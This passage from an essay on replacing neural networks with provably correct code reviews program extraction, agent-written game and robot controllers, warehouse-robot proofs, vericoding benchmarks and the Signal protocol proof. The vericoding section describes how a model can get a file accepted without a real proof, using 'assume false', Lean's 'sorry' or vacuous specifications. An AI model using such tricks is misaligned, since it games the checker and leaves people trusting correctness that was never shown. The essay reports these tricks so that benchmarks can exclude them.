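Partial replacement already makes the models worse, even though it starts with the easiest parts. Hayes and colleagues found that perplexity rises less when a program matches its head better, and that a substantial fraction of heads have no program with agreement above 60%. If replacing each quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16%, as the first does, replacing them all would raise it by 81% (1.16⁴ ≈ 1.81). The true figure would probably be far higher because the later quarters match so much worse. All the feed-forward layers would also still be neural.

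*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* shows mathematically that the effect of changing one pathway in a transformer can depend on what happens in another pathway that feeds the same component. Two replacements that are harmless separately may therefore cause errors together, and testing each one alone would not reveal them.

Errors compound, however, only when the programs are approximate. A program that captures a part's rule exactly, like the one MIPS extracted for binary addition, has no error to pass on. Avoiding compounding in a language model this way therefore depends on whether the model consists of parts with exact rules.

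Much of what a transformer does seems to combine stored facts with judgement about matters of degree. In the invented sentence "She put the vase on the shelf and it broke", most readers take "it" to be the vase. If we change "vase" to "anvil", "it" is more likely the shelf. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program that uses only word order and grammar would interpret "it" the same way in both. To do better, it would need to know how easily vases, anvils and shelves break, and how to weigh this against everything else in the text. A language model needs such knowledge and judgement for an enormous range of objects and situations.

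Hayes and colleagues spent little money, allowed one revision per program and used a model that is now old, so their results show only what a first attempt could do. It might also be better to train readable parts from the start than to replace unreadable ones later. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) reports that feed-forward layers can be rebuilt from explicit operations on fuzzy sets "at no cost to language-model quality". Membership in a fuzzy set is a matter of degree, so a story can belong to the set of sad stories to degree 0.7, which suits graded judgement well. But a part with readable operations can still hold a vast amount of learned detail.

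### How long would the program be?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much detail a model can store by training small GPT-style transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. A model can predict such a sequence only if it has memorised it, so the improvement in its predictions measures how many bits it has stored. As they added data, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

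For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

The model takes up about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter, so the equivalent program would be roughly a ninth of the size. If each character of readable code carries two bits of information (a rough assumption), the program would still need 14.4 billion characters, or 360 million lines of 40 characters each.

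The estimate could be off by a factor of several. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter in a different family of transformers, which would reduce the program's estimated size to 0.8 gigabytes. The largest model for which Morris and colleagues list a capacity has about 7 million parameters, so applying their figure to 8 billion parameters means extrapolating a thousandfold.

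The capacity figure of 3.6 gigabytes is best read as the size of a program that stores as much as a full model can. The model is probably full, because its training text took up around 7,000 gigabytes. An equivalent program might still be shorter if the model uses part of its capacity for general patterns, and it might have to be longer to reproduce every output probability to the last digit.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives evidence on which parts of a transformer could shrink. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer models did not recall significantly more than older ones of the same size.

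Skills such as reasoning and following instructions behave differently from facts. Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on standard tests. Li's explanation is that a fact such as the year a contest began can't be worked out from anything else. Recording a year known to lie between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, however clever the model's design.

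Skills therefore seem to be much more compressible than facts, which is encouraging for extraction. But fitting a skill into a smaller network doesn't mean that anybody can write it as code.

### Putting the facts in a database

A short program can look facts up in a database, so they don't have to be written as code. A few gigabytes is an ordinary size for a database, and a proof about the program can treat the entries as arbitrary, as with the translation program's dictionary.

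Suppose a program answers questions about medicines from a database. We could try to prove that, for every possible database and question, the program never recommends more than the maximum dose listed for the medicine it names. Another advantage of a database over a network is that people can inspect and correct its entries. Li cites research in which looking facts up worked for obscure subjects where models' own memory failed.

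This reply answers the objection for the storage of explicit facts, which may take up a large part of the 3.6 gigabytes, but it leaves open how the program would interpret a question. A short program can look up a medicine by name, but if someone asks about "the little white pills my mother takes for her heart", it first has to identify the medicine. If a neural network does this, it may pick the wrong medicine, and the program will then correctly report a safe dose of that medicine. The verified Pong tree had the same weakness, because it relied on other code to find the ball.

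Graded judgement doesn't fit into a table either. A database could score every object for how easily it breaks, but the right reading of "it broke" also depends on how high the shelf was, what happened in the previous sentence and whether the speaker is joking. No list can cover all the combinations, so the program needs a rule for weighing these factors, and nobody knows how to write one.

Someone would also have to fill the database. If the facts come from reference works, the network contributes nothing and the result is an ordinary database. If they come from the network, people have to check them, because models generate false information. Li found that in 2024 GPT-4o had information about a hacking contest at a Chinese university but generated false names for its challenges.

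It is also unknown how much would remain after the facts were moved out. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, skills and language, but does not measure the shares. If facts took up 90% of the 3.6 gigabytes, the rest would still be 360 megabytes, or 36 million lines on the assumptions above, and a proof could not treat those lines as arbitrary data.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they find it plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, as the induction heads suggest. The capability objection is therefore strong against replacing a general-purpose language model and much weaker against replacing one well-defined skill. For a single skill, extracting the program from the weights may even be unnecessary, since a model can write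 code for the task when asked.

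## Controllers written by coding agents

In 2026, several teams used coding agents to write controllers for games and simulated robots. Coding agents are language models that can read files, edit code and run it with little help from people. The finished program chooses every action without the language model. This is a working version of Tegmark and Omohundro's first route, in which the model that has the knowledge writes the code. However, only one of the teams proved anything about its program.

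Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of agent-written controllers with trained networks in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model*. They gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the source code of simulated tasks and asked it to write policies. Running on GPT-6 Astra, Codex wrote code that outscored a standard reinforcement-learning network on 15 of 16 tasks.

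### From source code to policy

A simulator's source code states how each action changes the situation and what earns a reward. A network trained by reinforcement learning has to infer this from practice, while a coding agent can read it. Codex worked as follows:

1. Read the source code, the task description and the format of the inputs and actions.
2. Write a policy as a Python function.
3. Run the policy, study the scores and the recorded play, and revise the code.
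4. Test promising versions on 100 episodes, each a complete attempt at the task.
5. After at most 1,600 episodes per task, submit the version with the best 100-episode score.

Zhang and colleagues did not let Codex train models or load trained weights for these tasks. The finished policies received the same observations as the networks. In team games, each player ran its own copy of the program and saw only its own surroundings. The average cost of using the language model ranged from $0.91 to $26 per task, depending on the benchmark.

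### Scores and practice

The 16 tasks come from four benchmarks, which cover StarCraft battles, coordination among groups of simple agents, navigation on a grid, and physics tasks such as landing a spacecraft. Zhang and colleagues compared the code with two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods learn only from the rewards that actions earn, while model-based methods also learn to predict the results of actions.

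The table shows half of the tasks. The scores are for the model-free network and the code, and higher is better. The steps measure the simulator practice needed to reach a set target, such as winning 80% of battles. For the networks, the step count is from the faster of the two methods.

| Task | Network's score | Code's score | Network's steps | Code's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 against 5 | 70% | 100% | 1,617,569 | 19,409 |
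| StarCraft, 8 against 9 | 95% | 85% | 320,452 | 27,413 |
| StarCraft, 6 against 24 | 0% | 99% | 2,002,383 | 47,744 |
| Five agents spreading out | −186 | −83 | 2,433,333 | 3,158 |
| Grid: find a key, open a door | 0% | 100% | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Grid: remember a cue | 22% | 100% | never | 1,221 |
| Landing a spacecraft, no wind | 228 | 290 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Walking on two legs | 209 | 296 | 633,333 | 529,773 |

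The step counts are averages over the runs that reached the target. Two of the code's three runs reached it in the 8-against-9 battle, and one of the network's three runs reached it in the 6-against-24 battle.

In the key-and-door task, the code reached the target with less than 1/200 of the practice the network needed, but it needed almost as much practice as the network to walk. The model-based networks outscored the code on both walking tasks, the 8-against-9 battle, and a task in which agents must communicate.

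Some of the networks could probably have done much better. Zhang and colleagues stopped training after about two million steps in StarCraft and ten million elsewhere, so a score of 0% means only that the network had not learned to win by then. They also note that the model-free network struggled on grid tasks that require remembering earlier views, which a program can do by storing them in a variable. The code's scores are slightly inflated because each is the best 100-episode result among the versions Codex tried.

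The step counts don't include anything GPT-6 Astra learned before it saw the task. Codex needed little practice because of that earlier learning.

### Where the knowledge came from

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks without giving Codex the source code, though it could still read the task descriptions and learn from trial runs. The average win rate in StarCraft fell only from 96% to 92%, still far above the model-free network's 43%, and the success rate on the grid tasks stayed at 100%. In both versions of the spacecraft task, the code written without the source did slightly better. The largest loss was in walking, where the average score fell from 296 to 236 and varied much more between runs.

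The source code mattered more when Codex could not practise. In one experiment, Codex had to control a robot arm in a simulated kitchen using only recordings of earlier attempts, few of which had succeeded. Its policies completed all four kitchen tasks in 92% of episodes with the source code and in 3% without it. The recordings showed when the robot earned a reward but not which object it had just moved into place. Codex could work that out from the rules in the source code.

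On six tasks that involve following written instructions on a grid, Codex wrote policies that succeeded in every test. It had read only the source code and the task information, with no practice or recordings. The best of the six trained methods succeeded 65% of the time on average, with 2,000 expert demonstrations per task.

These experiments don't settle Tegmark's conjecture about the extractable fraction, because in each one Codex had trial runs or could have drawn on written sources. In the instruction-following experiment, it had no trial runs but could read the rules. In the experiment without source code, it had trial runs and may also have known the rules, because the benchmarks had been public for years and GPT-6 Astra had probably seen their code in training. Its StarCraft programs retreat between shots and concentrate fire on one enemy at a time, which are standard tactics among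 human players. Zhang and colleagues also did not have GPT-6 Astra play the games directly, so its programs' scores can't be compared with its own.

### Where the code lost

Zhang and colleagues also tested Codex on D4RL, a standard set of recordings for training controllers without further practice. For each group, the table compares Codex's average score with that of the best of six trained methods. A score of 100 corresponds to a reference expert, and a policy can score higher.

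| Task | Best trained method | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through mazes | 62 | 177 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 63 | 72 |
| Using a robot arm in a kitchen | 54 | 90 |
| Running, hopping and walking | 81 | 60 |
| Using a robot hand | 35 | 17 |

The code did well on tasks that mainly required planning a route or a sequence of actions, but poorly on those that required precise coordination of many joints. The extracted decision trees had also fallen furthest behind their networks on simulated running and walking.

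The recordings could be misleading. Codex chose one walking controller for predicting the recorded actions more accurately in situations that had led to high rewards, but when Zhang and colleagues ran it, it scored 3.7 and moved the robot backwards in at least 67 of 100 episodes. The controller may have had the same problem as a decision tree fitted only to its network's play.

Several of these controllers are also programs only in a weak sense. They choose an action by looking up recorded states similar to the current one and combining the actions taken there. One controller for a hopping robot used 48,000 recorded states. The robot's behaviour depends on these records, so a proof about it would have to account for thousands of unexplained numbers, much as a proof about a network would.

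The code could also fail when conditions changed. When Zhang and colleagues cut the fighters' sight range from 9 to 5 map units, the win rate in one StarCraft battle dropped from 100% to 6%. Codex then revised the code once, without trial runs, and the win rate rose to 34%, about the same as for networks retrained with the shorter range. Codex also adapted its 8-against-9 policy to larger battles without practice, and the adapted code won 94% of battles with 10 against 11 but none with 27 against 30.

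### A battle plan in 20 lines

The shortest complete program that Zhang and colleagues print is for the battle of 6 fighters against 24. It is about 20 lines of Python, and each fighter follows these rules:

1. If you are dead, do nothing.
2. On the first step, move in a preset direction: two fighters go west, one south and three east. On the second step, one of them goes east again.
3. Until step 12, move south unless an enemy is within a distance of 1.1.
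4. If any enemies are in range, attack the one with the lowest value of 10 × max(0, d − 1) + h, where d is its distance and h is its remaining health, from 0 to 1.
5. If there is nothing to attack, wait until step 30. Then go north, or east if the way north is blocked.

Under the formula in rule 4, the score of an enemy within a distance of 1 is just its health, so the fighters attack the weakest enemy beside them first. An enemy at a distance of 1.2 scores at least 2, which is more than any enemy within a distance of 1 can score, so the fighters attack it only when no enemy is beside them.

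Some facts about this program are easy to prove. For example, it never attempts an illegal action, provided that living fighters may always stop. This is because the program chooses an action in seven places, and in each, a living fighter either takes an action that the game has marked as legal or stops.

Proving that the fighters win is much harder, even though the program is short. The proof would have to cover six copies of the program and 24 enemies for up to 400 steps, using a mathematical model of StarCraft II, whose engine is closed source. The source code available to Codex was presumably that of the research software built around the game. The specification would also have to allow for some losses, because the reported average and spread imply that two of the three policies for this battle won all 100 validation games and the third won 98.

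For the key-and-door task, a complete proof looks feasible. The 8-by-8 grid has 36 cells inside its outer walls. The player can start in at most 36 cells, facing any of four directions, and the key can be in at most 36 cells. The dividing wall and its door have at most 6 × 6 possible positions. The number of layouts is therefore at most

36 × 4 × 36 × 6 × 6 = 186,624

If the policy makes no random choices, running it once on every layout could prove that it always succeeds, and a computer could probably do this within hours. Zhang and colleagues validated each policy on 100 episodes. A perfect score on 100 random layouts rules out only failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

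The controller for one of the mazes is another good candidate. Near the goal, it sets a desired velocity that points to the centre and shrinks as the distance does. It then accelerates in proportion to the difference between the desired and actual velocities. Engineers know how to prove that this kind of feedback is stable when the physics is linear, and Codex had fitted a linear model of the motion to 3.9 million recorded moves. But the model leaves out collisions with walls, so a proof based on it would not cover the whole maze.

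### Writing programs and searching for them

Jiayi Weng, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, proposed a similar method, Heuristic Learning, in a 2026 blog post. A coding agent revises rule-based Python controllers using rewards, logs, tests and replays. According to *Heuristic Learning*, Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's summary of the work, GPT-5.4 wrote a controller that scored the theoretical maximum of 864 points in the Atari game Breakout. Other controllers reportedly matched or beat PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, on several Atari and robot tasks.

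*Jiayi Weng* (2026), another summary, describes a controller for a research version of the shooting game Doom. The controller uses a standard image-processing library and receives no map or object coordinates, so it apparently has to find the enemies in the picture. This is harder than the StarCraft tasks, where the game supplies each visible enemy's distance and health. It is still easier than detecting pedestrians, who vary far more in appearance than Doom's monsters, which the game draws from a fixed set of pictures.

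Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, tested whether a coding agent finds better programs than a plain search. They built 14 games and a small programming language for controlling a character in them. Programs in this language can measure distances and directions, for example, and choose the direction that maximises some formula. They compared three methods, each with 20 minutes per game:

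- Codex, running on GPT-5.5, wrote and tested whole programs.
- A laptop tested every program up to a certain size, skipping redundant ones such as those containing "not not A".
- Codex wrote the outline of a program with a gap in it, and the search filled the gap.

Codex alone scored 0.76 and the two combined scored 1.23, on a scale where the search alone averaged 1.00. The search tested about two million programs per game, and Codex tested about 540. In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear. Codex missed the plan that the search found, which was to keep pressing the button until the map was full of cheese and only then collect it.

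The search succeeded because the language is compact, despite Tegmark and Omohundro's doubts about searching for programs. Even so, the number of programs grows very quickly with depth. In a toy language with one symbol and one operation that joins two expressions, there are 26 expressions up to depth 4, 677 up to depth 5 and 458,330 up to depth 6. The search never got beyond expressions of size 30, while Codex wrote some of size 163.

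Gumin and colleagues also trained networks with PPO for 100 million frames per game. The best programs from the combined method beat the networks in ten games, tied in one and lost in three, but PPO had the higher average score because it won two games by wide margins. In one of them, the network scored 157 and the program 24, since the network could press a button much faster than the small language allows. Restricting the language made good programs easier to find, but it ruled out the best policy in this game.

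The scoring favoured the programs because each policy's score is its worst result over 5 to 50 random starts. The program searches tried to maximise that score, whereas PPO trains for high average reward. The worst result is often more relevant to safety, but a network trained to avoid bad results might have scored closer to the programs.

### Warehouse robots and the only proof

In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) used human-directed coding agents to write programs that coordinate fleets of robots. On the most crowded map from a 2024 competition, 800 robots share 819 free cells. The agent's program completed 4,253 tasks there on average, 35% more than the better of the two leading entries. It led by 7% to 11% on the less crowded versions. The search took 42 hours and cost about $700.

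Their second program, CGAR, runs a simulated warehouse with 65 robots. It completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 for the software that the warehouse company KNAPP had tuned for that site. Developing it took 178 hours and about $4,800. Human engineers wrote the competing programs in both cases, so the results show that coding agents can outdo expert programmers, but not how code compares with networks.

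CGAR is the only program described here that comes with a proof. It relies on a set of floor positions called core nodes, which are far enough apart that robots standing on them never touch. There is always at least one more core node than there are robots, so when every robot is on a core node, at least one core node is empty. The robots can then shift around like the tiles of a sliding puzzle until any given robot reaches any given node.

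CGAR lets a robot move only if two conditions hold:

- The space it sweeps through does not overlap with any other robot's path or position.
- Afterwards, there is still a plan for returning all robots to core nodes.

The first condition rules out collisions, and the second prevents permanent traffic jams. If the oldest job has waited too long, CGAR stops normal traffic, returns every robot to a core node and moves the robot with that job towards its goal. On a test layout with 16 robots and 17 core nodes, getting that robot to the core node that serves its goal takes at most 16 × 16 = 256 moves between nodes. New jobs go to the back of the queue, so the robots complete every job in finite time unless someone cancels or replaces it.

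The rest of CGAR is rules of thumb for moving orders quickly, and the proof doesn't depend on them because they can only propose moves. A shield around a network works the same way. The first version enforced the guarantee so rigidly that robots moved almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. Later versions let many robots move at once whenever the conditions held. The final program kept its guarantee and beat the company's software by 59%.

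But CGAR is not formally verified. Its proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose and covers the algorithm, not the code. The proof assumes that the program carries out its checks correctly and that every movement finishes. The second assumption would be false if a robot broke down in an aisle. Eder and colleagues also say that their coding agents produced "monolithic implementations that are challenging for developers to audit or modify." Verifying the program would require proving that the checks and the emergency procedure are correctly coded and that no other part of the program can bypass them.

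The other programs were only tested. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 episodes per policy, Gumin and colleagues used 5 to 50 random starts, and Eder and colleagues ran their competition program eight times on each version of the map. The summaries of Weng's work report scores but no proofs.

### The capability objection in simulated control

These results show that the capability objection does not hold for every task. In many simulated control tasks, a program of modest size performs as well as or better than the trained networks researchers compared it with, and a coding agent can write it for a few dollars. The agent can do this using the language model's own knowledge and some trial runs, without anyone first training a network for the task and working out what it learned.

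The objection still applies to precise movement, where the code performed worse than networks and sometimes became unreadable. It also applies to perception, since most of these programs, like the extracted Pong trees, receive ready-made variables such as the distance to an enemy or the angle of a joint.

Practice is also much easier in a simulator, where Codex could fail hundreds of times without doing any damage and could read the rules that governed every outcome. Zhang and colleagues suggest that digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real equipment, could extend the method to real tasks, but they warn that differences between the simulation and reality can make the policies unreliable. Engineers who know a factory's pump and tank well may be able to build a good simulation of them, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how a busy street behaves.

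A readable simulator also helps with verification, because proving what a controller will achieve requires a precise model of its environment. In the key-and-door task, the source code that Codex read to learn how the door works could also serve as the model for the proof. Most of these programs lack such proofs, which are therefore among the easiest to add in tasks where coding agents can read the rules.

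## Language models that write code with proofs

Most of the controllers that coding agents wrote for games and robots came without a proof. In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification, and a language model writes both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a model turns a request in ordinary language into code that may have bugs. Vericoding automates writing the code and proving it correct, two of the four tasks that Tegmark, who is also an author of this paper, listed with Omohundro in 2023.

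### One small function

Suppose we want a function that finds the largest number, m, in a list. In Dafny, the language used for the MIPS adder, a person would write conditions that amount to this:

- Requires: the list contains at least one number.
- Ensures: every number in the list is at most m.
- Ensures: m is one of the numbers in the list.

The "requires" line is a precondition, which the caller must guarantee. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which the function's result must satisfy. If either postcondition were left out, a useless program could pass. The function could return the sum of the numbers' absolute values if the last line were missing, or simply the first number if the middle line were.

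The model then writes the program, which sets m to the first number, goes through the rest of the list, and replaces m whenever it finds a greater number. This is enough to run the function but not to verify it, because the list can have any length and the verifier can't check the loop pass by pass. The model therefore writes loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The important ones here are that m is at least as large as every number examined so far, and that m is in the list.

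Dafny turns all this into logical formulas and passes them to the solver Z3, which tries to prove that:

1. The invariants hold at the start, when m equals the only number examined.
2. If they hold before a pass, they also hold after it.
3. Once the loop has examined the whole list, they imply the postconditions.

Dafny also checks that the loop ends. If every proof succeeds, it accepts the program for all lists of every length.

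If the model had written "less than" instead of "greater than", step 2 would fail and Dafny would report where. But Dafny would also reject the correct program if the model left out the invariant about the numbers examined so far, because the verifier relies on invariants to establish what is true after a loop. So a rejection doesn't mean the program is wrong. The model receives the error message and tries again.

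A model can also get a file accepted without proving anything. The Dafny statement "assume false" makes the verifier assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs called "sorry". Bursuc and colleagues reject solutions that contain such tricks, and they don't let the model edit the specification.

### The 2025 benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verification system for the language Rust) and 7,141 in Lean. They took these from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. They deleted any existing code and proofs, and used language models to translate many specifications from one language to another. Nine models then attempted the tasks that passed quality checks. For most tasks, each model had one attempt and four chances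 to correct it.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% in the last column combine the results of nine models, and no single model achieved them. Pooling is fair here because the proof checker identifies a correct answer whichever model wrote it, but it requires running all nine. The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 42%.

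Bursuc and colleagues also report progress on the easier task of verifying existing code. On DafnyBench, the success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 96% for all the models together. The best single model reached 89%, which is the fairer comparison with 68%.

Even a very small program can be hard to prove. One group of 62 tasks covers arithmetic on large numbers, including binary addition, the task of the MIPS adder. The specification for binary addition requires the inputs and output to contain only 0s and 1s, and the output to represent the sum of the inputs. It doesn't mention carries, and it doesn't limit numbers to ten digits, so a program that returned 0 for 1,023 + 1, as the verified MIPS adder does, would fail. The nine models together solved 48% of the group in Dafny and only 5% in Verus, even though each had ten attempts per task.

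### Why the languages differ

Integers in Dafny have no size limit, but Verus checks Rust code, where integers have a fixed size and can overflow. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Dafny with a function that adds up the numbers from 0 to n, with the postcondition that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. The largest 32-bit signed integer is 2,147,483,647, and the sum exceeds it when n reaches 65,536. A Verus version therefore has to limit n or use a larger integer type, and the proof has to show that no step overflows.

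Verus also separates the numbers in specifications from the numbers the program computes with, and the models often confused the two when translating. Verus is newer than Dafny, so there is less code to learn from. Even Dafny is rare. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files.

Dafny and Verus leave most of the reasoning to a solver, while a Lean proof is a series of commands, each of which simplifies or splits up what remains to be proved. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did poorly in Lean mainly because the Lean proofs they had trained on were about mathematics, not code. The test also put the models at a disadvantage, because a person writing Lean sees what remains to be proved after every command, but the models were shown this only when a whole attempt failed. The 27% is partly a result of this simple set-up, and agents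 that can run Lean as they work have since done far better.

### When the specification is wrong

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. If the same percentages applied to Verus, about 34% of its tasks, rather than 44%, would have a solution to the problem the source intended. The true figure may be lower, because the inspection found many weak specifications in Verus but did not find this problem in Dafny. A specification can also reveal a solution. For example, the postcondition for summing the integers from 0 to n contains the formula n(n + 1)/2, which a model could return without writing the loop.

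Other faulty specifications lower scores by making a task impossible. The company Harmonic ran its prover, Aristotle, on the 189 tasks of Verina, a Lean benchmark. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that it proved 160 of the specifications correct and 23 false. Shanker's *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (2025) explains that it found a counterexample for each of the 23. A prover that could only confirm statements could therefore have scored at most 88%.

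The problem is worse when nobody supplies a specification and the model has to write one. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The system's prompt states the requirements as example tests, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of what Dafny proved was that the programs end and don't crash.

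Vempaty and colleagues emphasise that 1.9% of accepted programs have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. But they acknowledge that a postcondition written directly into the program can be just as meaningful, so the 5.3% with any postcondition is a fairer figure.

A postcondition can also be too weak to rule out wrong programs. In one of their examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. Their own system requires a separate specification, and Dafny accepts every component it delivers, yet 11% of these verified solutions failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 15% on another. Some of those failures may come from errors in translating Dafny to Rust rather than from bad specifications.

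### Success rates in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems could solve nearly all the tasks in several older benchmarks. A system by Breen and colleagues that lets Gemini 3.1 Pro revise its answer up to 20 times solved 92.7% of DafnyBench. On Verina, the best model in the original paper, *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026), proved 4.9% of the tasks in a single try. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* now claims 100% for the company's own prover. That is hard to reconcile with the 23 false statements Harmonic reported, unless the score counts disproofs or the prover was tested on corrected specifications.

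Specialised provers may not be necessary. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex get better results than systems built for writing proofs in Coq, another proof language.

These tests mostly use short programs, and Bursuc and colleagues' tasks typically take under 100 lines. VeruSAGE-Bench is closer to real work, with 849 proof tasks from eight open-source projects. The best agent in the original study solved over 80% of them. However, *SeVerus* (2026) points out that such tasks give the agent more help than a real project would. In its tests on six projects, agents succeeded less often and cost more as the surrounding proof material was removed.

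Language models still often fail to write both the program and the proof for harder problems. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming competition problems into Dafny, with a specification for each. Their system solved 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 solved 12% of all the problems in a single attempt. Success rates are much lower when the model also has to write the specification. On 687 competition problems in Rust, Vempaty and colleagues' system succeeded end to end in 7.8% of attempts, and they cite 5.5% as the best earlier result.

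Many of the verified competition programs were also too slow to use. Breen and colleagues compiled the 127 solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's original tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The specifications didn't limit running time, so a model could choose a slow method that was easier to prove correct. Compiling Dafny to Python also slows programs down. These results are direct evidence against assuming that verified software will be as fast as what it replaces. A specification can limit the number of steps, but then the model must also prove that the program stays within that limit.

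### Larger programs, and Signal

The largest verification projects of 2026 were much larger than the benchmark problems. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. People had taken six years to build the original, but the agents could follow its design and proofs.

The agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote new programs that check the answers of automated solvers. They produced 87,245 lines of Rust for three checkers verified with Verus, and another 44,653 lines in the proof language Isabelle. This is vericoding at nearly a thousand times the size of a benchmark task. Independent reviews and tests found faults in work that had passed the agents' own checks. One verified checker could still print the wrong verdict because of a fault in its output step.

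Tegmark's organisation, the Beneficial AI Foundation, chose the messaging app Signal as its large test case. On 21 April 2026, the foundation, Signal and the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean, announced a project called Signal Shot. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, its goal is to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. The plan is to translate the Rust code into Lean automatically and then prove theorems about the translation with help from AI.

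The Beneficial AI Foundation has worked on several parts of the project. Its *Formally Verifying* describes using Verus to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. A Lean version of that effort has a public map of which functions have a proof. Braga's *PQXDH in Lean* formalises the protocols that two phones use to agree on a secret key. In June, Lean FRO (2026) still called the whole project a "moonshot".

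In November, Google DeepMind announced a proof with much of the same scope. Its system, AlphaProof Code, verified the core of libsignal, the library inside the Signal app, in four weeks. People and models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents then wrote proofs about the compiled program that the processor executes, so the proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct. The agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million about the individual machine instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

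As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that each altered version was insecure. It found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the protocol it covered, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

The result supports Tegmark and Omohundro's premise that an untrusted AI can find a proof that a simple program then checks. But people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. Libnanews' *Signal* lists this requirement among the proof's limits. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components meet their specifications, and it covers one build of the library, not the whole app. Signal Shot's plan to verify the Rust source is still useful because many builds share that source.

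### Known tasks and knowledge only the network has

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for replacing networks depends on an AI being able both to write verified code for a task that people can already specify and to put into code what only the network has learned. The vericoding benchmark tests the first ability. Every task starts from a specification of what the program must do. Many of the sources had also included a finished program, which the team deleted.

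A side experiment by Bursuc and colleagues supports this reading. They gave the models a plain-language description of each Verina task along with the formal specification. In Dafny, the nine models together solved 86.6% of the tasks with the description and 87.3% without it. We would expect this if the specification already contained everything the models needed to know.

The pump example shows how much the second ability differs from the first. The pump's specification requires only that the flow never exceed 5, so a program that always outputs 0 satisfies it. A specification this weak would be a defect in a benchmark, but it is normal when engineers replace a network, because nobody can write down everything the network has learned. The specification omits the network's useful knowledge, such as cutting the flow to 2 when the coolant boils, so the proof checker gives the same result whether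 or not the program contains that knowledge. Vericoding scores could therefore reach 100% without any network having exported knowledge that only it contained.

The two abilities overlap somewhat, because a specification can be easy to write even when nobody knows a good program for it. "Find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is n" is one line (with the precondition that such numbers exist), but nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers when n is very large. A model that met this specification with a fast program would have contributed new knowledge. The specification would have to require speed, though, since a program that tries every possible divisor also meets it. The benchmark's tasks leave little room for such discoveries, because most come from exercises and libraries with known solutions.

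The Signal proof is an even clearer case of the first ability, because people had designed the protocol and written the library, and the AI proved properties of them.

Researchers could test both abilities together by adding a proof requirement to the fair test of Tegmark's conjecture, which uses unfamiliar tasks and allows no trial runs. The model would have to prove that its program has a safety property people have specified, and the researchers would also score the program's performance. Zhang and colleagues scored the performance of their StarCraft and robot programs, but those programs had no proofs and were developed with many trial runs. The vericoding benchmark includes proofs but doesn't measure performance beyond the specification.

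### Writing the network instead

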